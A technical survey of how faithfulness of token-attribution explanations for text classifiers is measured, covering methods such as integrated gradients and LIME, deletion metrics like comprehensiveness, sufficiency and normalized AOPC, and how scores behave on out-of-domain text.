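# Measuring the faithfulness of token-attribution explanations, in and out of a classifier's training domain

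## Token attributions and what it means for one to be faithful

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Feature attribution methods try to explain a single prediction by giving every token of the input (a word or part of a word) a number for its contribution. Software usually displays these numbers by highlighting the text. Developers use the highlights to look for errors in a model, and a doctor or a judge may use them to decide whether to rely on its prediction. All of these uses assume that the explanation is faithful, meaning that the highlighted words really influenced the prediction. Researchers measure faithfulness mostly by deleting the highlighted words, or keeping only those words, and recording how the prediction changes.

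In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) ran a phrase from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", through a sentiment classifier, which gave the positive class a probability of about 99%. One attribution method, integrated gradients, ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Suppose a second method had picked "beautiful", "and" and "words" instead. Which set is right about the model depends on how the classifier behaves, though most readers would choose the first because "and" carries no sentiment in English. The second set has some support, because when Crothers and colleagues deleted everything except "words", the probability of "positive" was still 94.6%. The word "words" may count for something in this model, or the model may simply output "positive" when it has little text to go on.

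### From class probabilities to a rationale

Many of the classifiers in this field are fine-tuned versions of BERT. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, class BERT as an encoder-only model, meaning that it processes all the tokens of a passage together, each in the context of those before and after it. Developers first train it to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means that they continue the training on labelled examples of one task, with a small output layer that produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores $s$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

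$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

For example, scores of 2.3 for "positive" and −2.3 for "negative" give probabilities of 99% and 1%. The predicted class $\hat{y}$ is the one with the highest probability. An explanation of the prediction explains $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, the probability of the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct.

An attribution method returns one number per token. To get a short explanation, the analyst keeps the $K$ tokens with the highest numbers as the rationale. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, describe two versions of this step, one that keeps the $K$ highest-scoring tokens wherever they appear and one that keeps an unbroken span of $K$ tokens. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, write a rationale as a string of ones and zeros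 over the text, so that "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" in the phrase above become (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0). In the rationale, a token that received nearly all the credit looks the same as one that only just ranked in the top $K$, and the analyst chooses $K$.

### How the methods compute their numbers

Attention is the cheapest source of scores, because the model computes it anyway. An attention layer builds a representation of the text as a weighted sum of the tokens' representations, with weights $\alpha_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The attribution for token $i$ is then just $\alpha_i$. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this reading on attention networks that predate BERT's dominance, by setting weights to zero in trained classifiers. Zeroing the single largest weight usually left the decision unchanged. In ten of their 16 models with a contextual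 encoder, removing items in order of the gradient (how fast the output changes as each weight changes) reached a different decision with fewer removals than the attention order did, for more than half of the test texts. They also tried the product of the two, which Chrysostomou and Aletras call scaled attention. With $p$ short for $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, it is

$$\alpha_i \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

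Input times gradient applies the same idea to the input itself, using $x_i \cdot \partial p / \partial x_i$. Here $x_i$ is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, and implementations commonly sum the products over that list to get one score. The method is known to understate a feature's effect where the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The function rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but its slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. Input times gradient therefore gives the feature a score of 0.034 at $x = 1$, although its effect is almost thirty times as large.

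Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, repairs this by collecting slopes along the whole way from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

For text, the baseline is usually a sequence of all-zero embeddings. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In the example above, the method returns the full 0.993.

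*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLift, which also starts from a reference input. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference and passes the differences back through the network once. The resulting contributions satisfy $\sum_i C_i = \Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the change in the output. According to Sarpong and Commey, one form of DeepLift comes close to integrated gradients in simple networks, but this result does not extend to networks with attention layers or skip connections, such as BERT, which has both.

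LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many copies of a text with random words missing, record the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$, and fit a linear model $g$ to those outputs by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

with a limit on the number of words $g$ may use. Here $z'$ records which words are present, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. LIME therefore builds its scores out of word deletion, the same operation that researchers later use to test them.

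Because there are so many definitions of attribution, two methods can disagree without either containing a mistake. Sarpong and Commey show this for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature, because only that feature changes between the baseline and the input. Both answers are correct for their own baselines. Similarly, the two sets of highlights for the film review might both be computed correctly, and we can't tell which one better describes the model by checking the arithmetic.

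### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier papers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, which for a classifier is the computation that led from the input to the output. "Beautiful, images, solemn" is the more plausible rationale, but it may or may not be faithful.

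Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why the distinction matters in practice with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's actual grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They also use a hypothetical system to show that a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. The system highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nonsensical highlights would warn them of errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

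From this they draw two rules for evaluation. A test of faithfulness should not use people's judgements of an explanation's quality, since anyone able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. It should also not use human-provided gold labels, because they bring in expectations about what the model should do, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

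Replacing them is harder, because nobody has a formal definition of a model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on unstated assumptions. Some tests assume that models with identical predictions reason identically, and penalize a method that explains such models differently. Others require similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Deletion tests depend on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They report this assumption without endorsing it, and counterexamples are easy to construct. Shrikumar and colleagues show a small network in which either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output, so removing just one changes nothing. A review containing both "superb" and "wonderful" could work the same way. A test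 that removed only "superb" would then show no effect, even though the model uses the word.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so for any method there will be inputs on which the explanation misrepresents the model. Researchers who look for such counterexamples will always find them and conclude "not faithful", which doesn't help anyone choose a method. Jacovi and Goldberg call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. Measuring by region is directly relevant to text from new sources, because a method could be faithful enough for a classifier on film reviews but not for the same classifier on restaurant reviews. They left open how to measure the degree.

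### Why there is normally no answer key

Attributions for a network such as BERT can't be checked against the true contributions, because no list of true contributions exists. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that none of the empirical tests they could think of separated three sources of error: errors in the model, errors in the attribution method, and side effects of altering the input. They therefore argued from axioms instead. Serrano and Smith considered searching for the smallest set of items whose removal changes a decision, but the number of subsets to check doubles with every item, and 20 tokens already yield more than a million. Even a completed search would cover only one way of removing items.

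The words that human annotators mark as evidence for a label are a poor guide to which words a classifier relies on. Carton and colleagues examined these marked words, called rationales, in six datasets and found that the classifiers' predictions often did not depend on them in the expected way. In one Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, the annotator had marked only one. Deleting the marked attack changed the predicted probability by 0.1 percentage points, presumably because the other attack was still there.

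If a model is simple enough to inspect, an attribution can be checked against the features the model actually uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one text, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence about LIME on small, transparent models, but weaker evidence about LIME on a fine-tuned BERT, whose architecture is designed to capture interactions between words.

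### What "fidelity" refers to

Papers use "fidelity" for several different quantities, and a number reported under that name means little until one knows which.

Carton and colleagues use the term for two deletion scores taken together. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds up when only the rationale is kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when the rationale is removed. *SyntaxShap* (2024), on text generation, uses a measure close to sufficiency, the average change in the probability of the predicted next word when only the top-scoring words are kept.

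Crothers and colleagues mask tokens in order of importance until the predicted label changes. If this takes $c_m$ of the $n_m$ tokens in text $m$, then over $M$ texts

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{c_m}{n_m}$$

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports the fraction itself, under the heading "decision flip", so a lower number is better in that paper.

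In an older usage, the explanation is a small model, such as a decision tree, and fidelity is how often its predictions match the original model's. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) and *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) both define fidelity this way, and the latter reserves "faithfulness" for a deletion test. LIME's "local fidelity" is a related use of the word, for how well the linear model matches the classifier near one text.

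The film review shows how much these measures can differ. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%, a comprehensiveness of about 0.27. But the label never changed, however many words Crothers and colleagues masked, so the same ranking contributes a fidelity of zero under their formula.

### Text from outside the training domain

A classifier's training domain is the source of its training texts, for example film reviews from one website. Developers normally test the classifier on held-out texts from the same source. Domain shift is any difference in distribution between the training texts and the texts the classifier later processes. Out-of-domain text is natural, unaltered writing from another source, such as restaurant reviews given to a film-review classifier. Change over time is a milder form of domain shift, in which the source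 stays the same but the texts are newer than the training data and contain new products, names and slang. A text with words removed, such as "The … … and … words", differs from both because it is not ordinary writing from any source.

Domain shift often lowers accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in an archive of internet discussion groups. It correctly classified 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages divided equally between the two subjects, where guessing would get about 50%. LIME's explanations had pointed to the cause by highlighting "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers removed many such features and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original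 archive and rose to 69.0% on the web pages, as one would expect if the classifier had been relying on those features.

"Posting" is a bad reason to classify a text as atheist, but it appears to be a correct explanation of what this classifier does. Accuracy is how well a model's predictions match the world, and faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model, so the framework *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) lists them separately. For single predictions, Serrano and Smith likewise point out that a wrong output can have a faithful explanation. So when a film-review classifier is applied to a restaurant review and an attribution method highlights an irrelevant word, the classifier may be at fault, and the highlight may accurately show that it relied on that word.

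Chrysostomou and Aletras hypothesized before their out-of-domain experiments that faithfulness would fall along with accuracy. This was a reasonable guess, but the definitions don't require it. A lower faithfulness score would not be enough to confirm it either, because the classifier may respond differently to deleted words in unfamiliar text even when the explanations are as faithful as before.

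## How deletion scores are computed and what range they can take

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark from seven datasets in which human annotators had marked the evidence for each label. They also proposed two scores for whether a rationale influenced a prediction, and these have become the usual deletion tests for text classifiers. Both scores compare the probability of the predicted class before and after an edit to the text. Let $p_{\text{full}}$ be that probability for the whole text, $p_{\text{removed}}$ for the text without its rationale, and $p_{\text{kept}}$ for the rationale alone. Then

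$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{removed}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{kept}}$$

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it takes away what the classifier relied on, and low sufficiency, because the rationale alone should preserve the prediction. In the film-review example, the probability of "positive" was 99.1% for the whole phrase and 94.6% for "words" alone. As a one-word rationale, "words" therefore has a sufficiency of 0.045, which is nearly perfect even though the word may have had little to do with the prediction.

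Both scores lie between $p_{\text{full}} - 1$ and $p_{\text{full}}$, so their possible range depends on how confident the classifier was before any tokens were deleted. A prediction with 99% confidence can score anywhere from −0.01 to 0.99, and a prediction with 60% confidence anywhere from −0.40 to 0.60. A less confident classifier therefore has a lower maximum comprehensiveness, however good its explanations are.

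Negative values mean that the edit made the classifier more confident. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive for comprehensiveness, since removing the reasons for a prediction should not strengthen it. Sufficiency was repeatedly negative in their own results. On a dataset of medical trial reports, where their classifier was weak, the words that a gradient method ranked highest had a sufficiency of −0.138, averaged over rationales covering 1% to 50% of the text. On average, the classifier was more confident when given only these extracts than when given the whole articles.

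Papers differ on whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better. Carton and colleagues subtract the drop from 1 so that higher is better for both scores, and Chrysostomou and Aletras follow them. Under this convention, the word "words" has a sufficiency of 0.955. A sufficiency of 0.05 can therefore describe an excellent rationale in one paper and a very poor one in another.

### Allowing for the prediction on a blank text

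Carton and colleagues examined a Wikipedia comment that reads "makes sense . have a good one ." The classifier correctly labelled it as containing no personal attack. The annotators had found no attack to mark, so the rationale was empty. It still scored 0.971 for sufficiency, where 1 is best, because the classifier had learned to predict "no attack" by default, even for an empty text.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far the prediction falls when the classifier gets no text at all. They call the fall the null difference. It depends on the balance of classes in the training data, on the bias terms inside the model and on how well calibrated its probabilities are. If $p_{\text{blank}}$ is the probability of the originally predicted class on a blank input, the unnormalized scores are

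$$\text{Suff}(r) = 1 - \max(0,\; p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{kept}}), \qquad \text{Comp}(r) = \max(0,\; p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{removed}})$$

and the normalized scores are

$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = \frac{\text{Suff}(r) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(r) = \frac{\text{Comp}(r)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\text{Suff}(\varnothing)$ is the sufficiency of an empty rationale, and Carton and colleagues clip both results to lie between 0 and 1.

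The formulas become simpler if none of these clamps takes effect. In that case $\text{Suff}(r) = 1 - p_{\text{full}} + p_{\text{kept}}$ and $\text{Suff}(\varnothing) = 1 - p_{\text{full}} + p_{\text{blank}}$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{blank}}$, and the denominator is $p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{blank}}$. So

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{blank}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{blank}}}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{removed}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{blank}}}$$

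Both normalized scores are shares of the gap between the classifier's output on a blank text and its output on the full text. Normalized sufficiency is the share that the rationale covers by itself, and normalized comprehensiveness is the share that is lost when the rationale is deleted. An empty rationale, such as the one for the polite Wikipedia comment, gets zero on both.

If every token added a fixed amount to the probability, normalized sufficiency and normalized comprehensiveness would be equal, because the rationale would add as much on its own as its removal would take away. A gap between them indicates that the tokens interact or that a clamp has taken effect. For example, if a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for a full-strength prediction, the rationale "superb" has a normalized sufficiency of 1 and a normalized comprehensiveness of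 0.

Normalization can more than double a comprehensiveness score. In the film-review phrase, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.274. The classifier kept the same label even when every word was masked, so its probability for that label must have stayed above 50%. If the fully masked phrase is used as the blank, the denominator, which is the gap between the full and blank predictions, is below 0.491. The normalized comprehensiveness is then above 0.55, more than twice the raw value. Dividing by a smaller gap magnifies a given drop more, which matters if the gap changes with the source of the text.

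Clamping negative drops to zero can raise the average score. Suppose that deleting a random word raises the probability by 0.1 in one text and lowers it by 0.1 in another. The average drop is zero under the ERASER formula but 0.05 under Carton and colleagues' formula, which clamps the negative value to zero. Carton and colleagues report that their results look similar without the clamp. If the classifier is at least as confident about the blank input as about the full text, the denominator is zero and the normalized scores are undefined without some further convention. The blank input also differs between papers. Carton and colleagues delete all words but keep the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the input, while Chrysostomou and Aletras use a sequence of zeros.

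Normalization changed some of Carton and colleagues' conclusions about human rationales. For RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained relative of BERT, the sufficiency of the "no attack" rationales fell sharply. On a fact-checking dataset, most of the difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims disappeared. A similar difference between positive and negative film reviews remained, so the model's default prediction could not have caused it.

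Carton and colleagues also found that the raw scores depend heavily on the model. Human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests on five of six datasets, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all six. Even a single model's scores kept fluctuating between passes over the training data after its accuracy had settled. They therefore warn against carelessly comparing scores across models.

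### Averaging over several amounts of deletion

All the formulas so far require a rationale of a particular length. DeYoung and colleagues first set this length to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) point out in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that this makes scores incomparable across datasets and leaves the length undefined where human rationales don't exist.

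The usual solution comes from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ranked the regions of an image by importance and replaced them with random pixels one after another, most important first. They recorded the classifier's output $f$ after every step. If the ranking is good, a plot of the output against the number of replaced regions falls steeply at first. The average fall over $L$ steps is

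$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. The name, area over the perturbation curve, refers to the space between the starting level and the falling curve.

Samek and colleagues plotted each method's AOPC relative to that of a random order, and one of their results is relevant to out-of-domain text. They tested a scene classifier on held-out images from its own training collection and on images from a different collection. A gradient-based method beat the random order on the first collection, at least for the first replacements, but did worse than random on the second. Their explanation was that gradients describe small local changes, and that training had not properly shaped the classifier's behaviour around images from the second collection.

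To compute comprehensiveness for text, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the five drops. For sufficiency, they keep only those tokens. Their printed formula also counts a step at which nothing is deleted, so for comprehensiveness it divides the sum of the five drops by six. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, use the same percentages but divide by five, which makes every comprehensiveness value 20% higher. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) leaves out the 1% step, and Chrysostomou and Aletras use 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), which introduces soft versions of the scores, uses the original five percentages with the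 normalized formulas.

Other researchers delete one token at a time until none is left and average over all the steps (Zhou and Shah, 2022, *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*; Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024, *Normalized AOPC*).

These choices affect the numbers considerably. Imagine a text of 100 tokens, each of which adds exactly 0.01 to the probability, from 0 for a blank text to 1 for the full text. Every ranking of the tokens is equally good, and the comprehensiveness depends only on the averaging:

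| Version | Better sufficiency | Amounts of text averaged | Comprehensiveness in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | lower | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50%, and a step with no deletion | 0.14 |
| Chan and colleagues | lower | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% | 0.17 |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | higher | 2, 10, 20, 50% | 0.21 |
| Zhou and Shah | lower | every number of tokens, including none | 0.50 |
| Edin and colleagues | lower | every number of tokens from one up | 0.51 |

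If a single token carried the whole prediction instead, and the ranking put it first, all the versions would give a value close to 1 except DeYoung and colleagues' formula, which would give 0.83. The percentages also mean little in short texts. In a 19-word sentence, 1% and 5% are both less than one word, so the two steps delete either the same single word or nothing, depending on the rounding.

Deletion scores depend on the model and the data as well as on the explanation, so DeYoung and colleagues also reported results for random token scores. On film reviews, random token scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, where higher is better, and a sufficiency of 0.330, where lower is better. LIME did clearly better on both, with 0.187 and 0.093. On a dataset of sentence pairs, attention had a worse sufficiency than random token scores (0.583 compared with 0.487) but a slightly better comprehensiveness.

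### Label flips and correlations

Several related scores use the same deletions but summarize the outcome differently. Chan and colleagues compared four of them with sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Two of the scores measure whether the predicted class changes. The simpler one deletes only the highest-ranked token and records whether the class changes. The other, the decision-flip fraction, is the share of tokens that must be deleted before the class changes. It equals 1 if the class never changes. Both scores depend on the classifier's default class. If the classifier predicts "positive" for an empty text, a positive prediction may remain unchanged through every deletion regardless of the ranking's quality, as happened with the film-review phrase.

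The other two are correlations. The first deletes each token separately and checks whether the probability falls further when the deleted token is more important. The second, monotonicity, starts from an empty text and adds tokens from the least to the most important. It measures how closely the probability follows the importance of the added tokens, on the assumption that the probability should keep rising.

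The scores also differ in how much computation they need. With five percentages, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each need five model runs per text beyond the original prediction. Across the three datasets in Chan and colleagues' comparison, the fraction-of-tokens score needed 39 runs on average and each correlation needed 87.

Different scores can also rank the same explanations differently. Chan and colleagues compared explanations from four attribution methods for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first by the fraction of tokens needed to flip the prediction and last by sufficiency.

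Zhou and Shah concluded that monotonicity is fundamentally flawed after testing a version of it on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. Random rankings got the best result, a correlation of 0.60 against 0.34 for LIME. A likely reason is that a good ranking adds the important words last, so the probability barely moves for most of the sequence and its small fluctuations weaken the correlation. Under a random order, the probability climbs more steadily.

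Zhou and Shah also point out that, for some of these scores, one attribution method is guaranteed to get the best value. Occlusion deletes each word separately and uses the change in the prediction as the word's attribution. The correlation based on separate deletions compares attributions with those same changes, so occlusion gets 1.0 by construction.

### Perfect attributions with different scores

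To find out whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the explanation alone, Edin and colleagues used models so simple that the correct attributions are known. Each takes four features that are either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$
$$f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1 when all four features are present. Because the models are linear, each present feature contributes its coefficient to the output. An attribution method that returns each model's four coefficients is therefore perfectly faithful to both.

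Comprehensiveness deletes the features from the most to the least important. For $f_1$ the order is $x_4, x_2, x_1, x_3$. The output falls by 0.4 after the first deletion, by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 after the second, by 0.9 after the third and by 1.0 after the fourth. The average of these falls is 3.0 / 4 = 0.75. Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency by deleting in the opposite order, which is another way of keeping the most important features longest. A low value is again better. The four calculations are:

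| Model and order of deletion | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, most important first (comprehensiveness) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| $f_1$, least important first (sufficiency) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$, most important first (comprehensiveness) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| $f_2$, least important first (sufficiency) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

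The explanations for $f_2$ look better on both scores, although neither set contains any error. The scores differ because $f_2$ gets most of its output from one feature, while $f_1$ spreads it over several. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable in a model, but they argue that researchers should measure it separately from faithfulness.

Carton and colleagues' normalization doesn't remove this difference. Both models output 1 for the full input and 0 for the blank one, so the denominator is 1 and the comprehensiveness values stay at 0.75 and 0.90. The normalization adjusts for a model's default prediction, and these two models have the same default.

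Deleting in random order gives an average of 0.625 for both models, halfway between each model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The correct attributions therefore score 0.125 above random for $f_1$ and 0.275 above random for $f_2$, so subtracting a random baseline doesn't make the two models' scores equal either.

Interactions between features have an even stronger effect. Edin and colleagues built two more models, one from OR operations and one from AND operations:

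$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$
$$f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

In $f_3$, either member of a pair is enough, as when a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful". Deleting $x_1$ changes nothing, and the output falls by 0.7 only when $x_2$ is deleted too. Even the best order produces cumulative falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, an average of 0.6. In $f_4$, both members of a pair are necessary, so deleting $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.7 and deleting $x_3$ next lowers it by the remaining 0.3. The cumulative falls are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925.

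Depending on how the features are ranked, comprehensiveness ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model $f_3$ and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model $f_4$. The worst possible ranking for the AND model therefore scores higher than the best possible ranking for the OR model.

Edin and colleagues suspect the related scores have similar problems. A classifier that relies on one word changes its label after one deletion, so a count of deletions makes its explanations look better than those for a classifier that relies on ten. Another test, sensitivity-n, requires the attributions of any deleted features to add up to the change in the output. This is impossible for $x_1 \lor x_2$. Deleting either feature alone changes nothing, so each attribution must be 0, but the two must add up to 1.

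### Rescaling to the best and worst possible order

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to find the highest and lowest AOPC that any order of deletion could produce for a given model and a given text, and to report where the actual order falls between them:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

This version of the formula is from the last line of the paper's algorithm. The equation in the main text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give values between −1 and 0 and is apparently a mistake. Under the correct formula, the perfect attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ both have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

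A normalized comprehensiveness of 0 is the score of the worst possible deletion order, not of a random one. For the two linear models, a random order scores exactly 0.5, so an explanation that scores 0.5 on them is no better than random.

The exact method tries every deletion order. This is easy for four features, which have 24 orders, but 12 features have 479,001,600. For longer texts Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up orders one token at a time. To find the upper limit, the search tries each token as the first deletion and keeps the $B$ candidates with the largest drop. It then extends each candidate with every remaining token, adds the new drop to the running total and keeps the $B$ largest totals, repeating this until every token has a place in the order. A second search keeps the smallest totals to find the lower limit.

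Zhou and Shah originally devised this search to ask why anyone would use a method such as LIME if a program could look directly for the ranking with the best score. On sentences averaging 19 words, their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020 with 100 candidates. LIME reached 0.682 and 0.033, and a random order reached 0.218 and 0.212. With a single candidate, the search still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

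If the limits are 0.020 and 0.740, LIME's comprehensiveness is about 0.92 of the way from the lower limit to the upper, and the random order's is about 0.28. These figures are rough because they come from averages over the test set rather than limits for each sentence.

However, the order with the best score isn't necessarily the most faithful. Zhou and Shah altered training texts so that only certain planted words could predict the label, so they knew what a successful classifier had to rely on. When they planted a single word, their search always ranked it first. When they instead replaced common words such as "a" and "in" throughout the text, only about 60% of the relevant words appeared at the top of the ranking, slightly fewer than with LIME. A method that scores below the upper limit may therefore still describe the model well.

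For a text of $N$ tokens, plain AOPC needs $N$ runs of the model, while the beam search for the limits needs about $BN^2$. With $B = 5$, Edin and colleagues needed about a minute on a high-end graphics processor to normalize BERT's scores for a text of 100 tokens, and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens. At that rate, a thousand of the longer texts would take about a week. The limits can be reused for every attribution method on the same model and text.

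For most datasets, five candidates were enough, and larger searches hardly changed the limits. For classifiers of news topics, the limits stabilized only at 1,000 candidates, even though the texts were fairly short. Edin and colleagues speculate that some groups of words in those texts matter only when all of them are deleted together, which a narrow search easily misses. If a search misses the best order, the upper limit it finds is too low and the normalized scores are too high.

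### How much the rankings change

Edin and colleagues applied the normalization to twelve publicly available classifiers across four architectures, and to eight attribution methods. The texts came from three datasets of reviews, one of news articles and one of sentence pairs. They deleted tokens by replacing them with a mask token, except with GPT-2.

They first calculated exact limits for 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 tokens. The upper limit was typically around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second. Because the classifiers differ in both architecture and training domain, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to unfamiliar text. The limits also varied considerably between reviews for each classifier.

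They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare rankings on longer texts before and after normalization. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Texts | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
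| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News articles | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The order of the models changed much more than the order of the attribution methods, except for sufficiency on sentence pairs. For reviews, most of the change was in sufficiency, while the ranking of models by comprehensiveness stayed fairly stable. The low correlation of 0.25 for news articles calls for some caution because there were only three classifiers, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

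Edin and colleagues conclude that researchers can skip normalization when they only rank methods for one model on one dataset, though they note that they tested too few models and tasks to be sure. The correlations for methods are high but not perfect because the limits differ between texts, so normalization gives some texts more weight in the average than before. If a model had the same limits for every text, normalization would stretch all its scores equally and could not reorder the methods.

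Scores can still differ between models after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method was DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all the network's layers. Its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may combine words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions, but they didn't examine the model's internals to check.

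The rankings shifted more on short texts than on long ones. Edin and colleagues suggest, but also have not tested, that a classifier uses only a few words of a long text. With a good ranking, most deletions then come after the prediction has collapsed or before it has begun to move, so the limits of different models are close together. If they are right, changing the text length alone can change the limits, which is a concern for any comparison between single sentences and full-length reviews.

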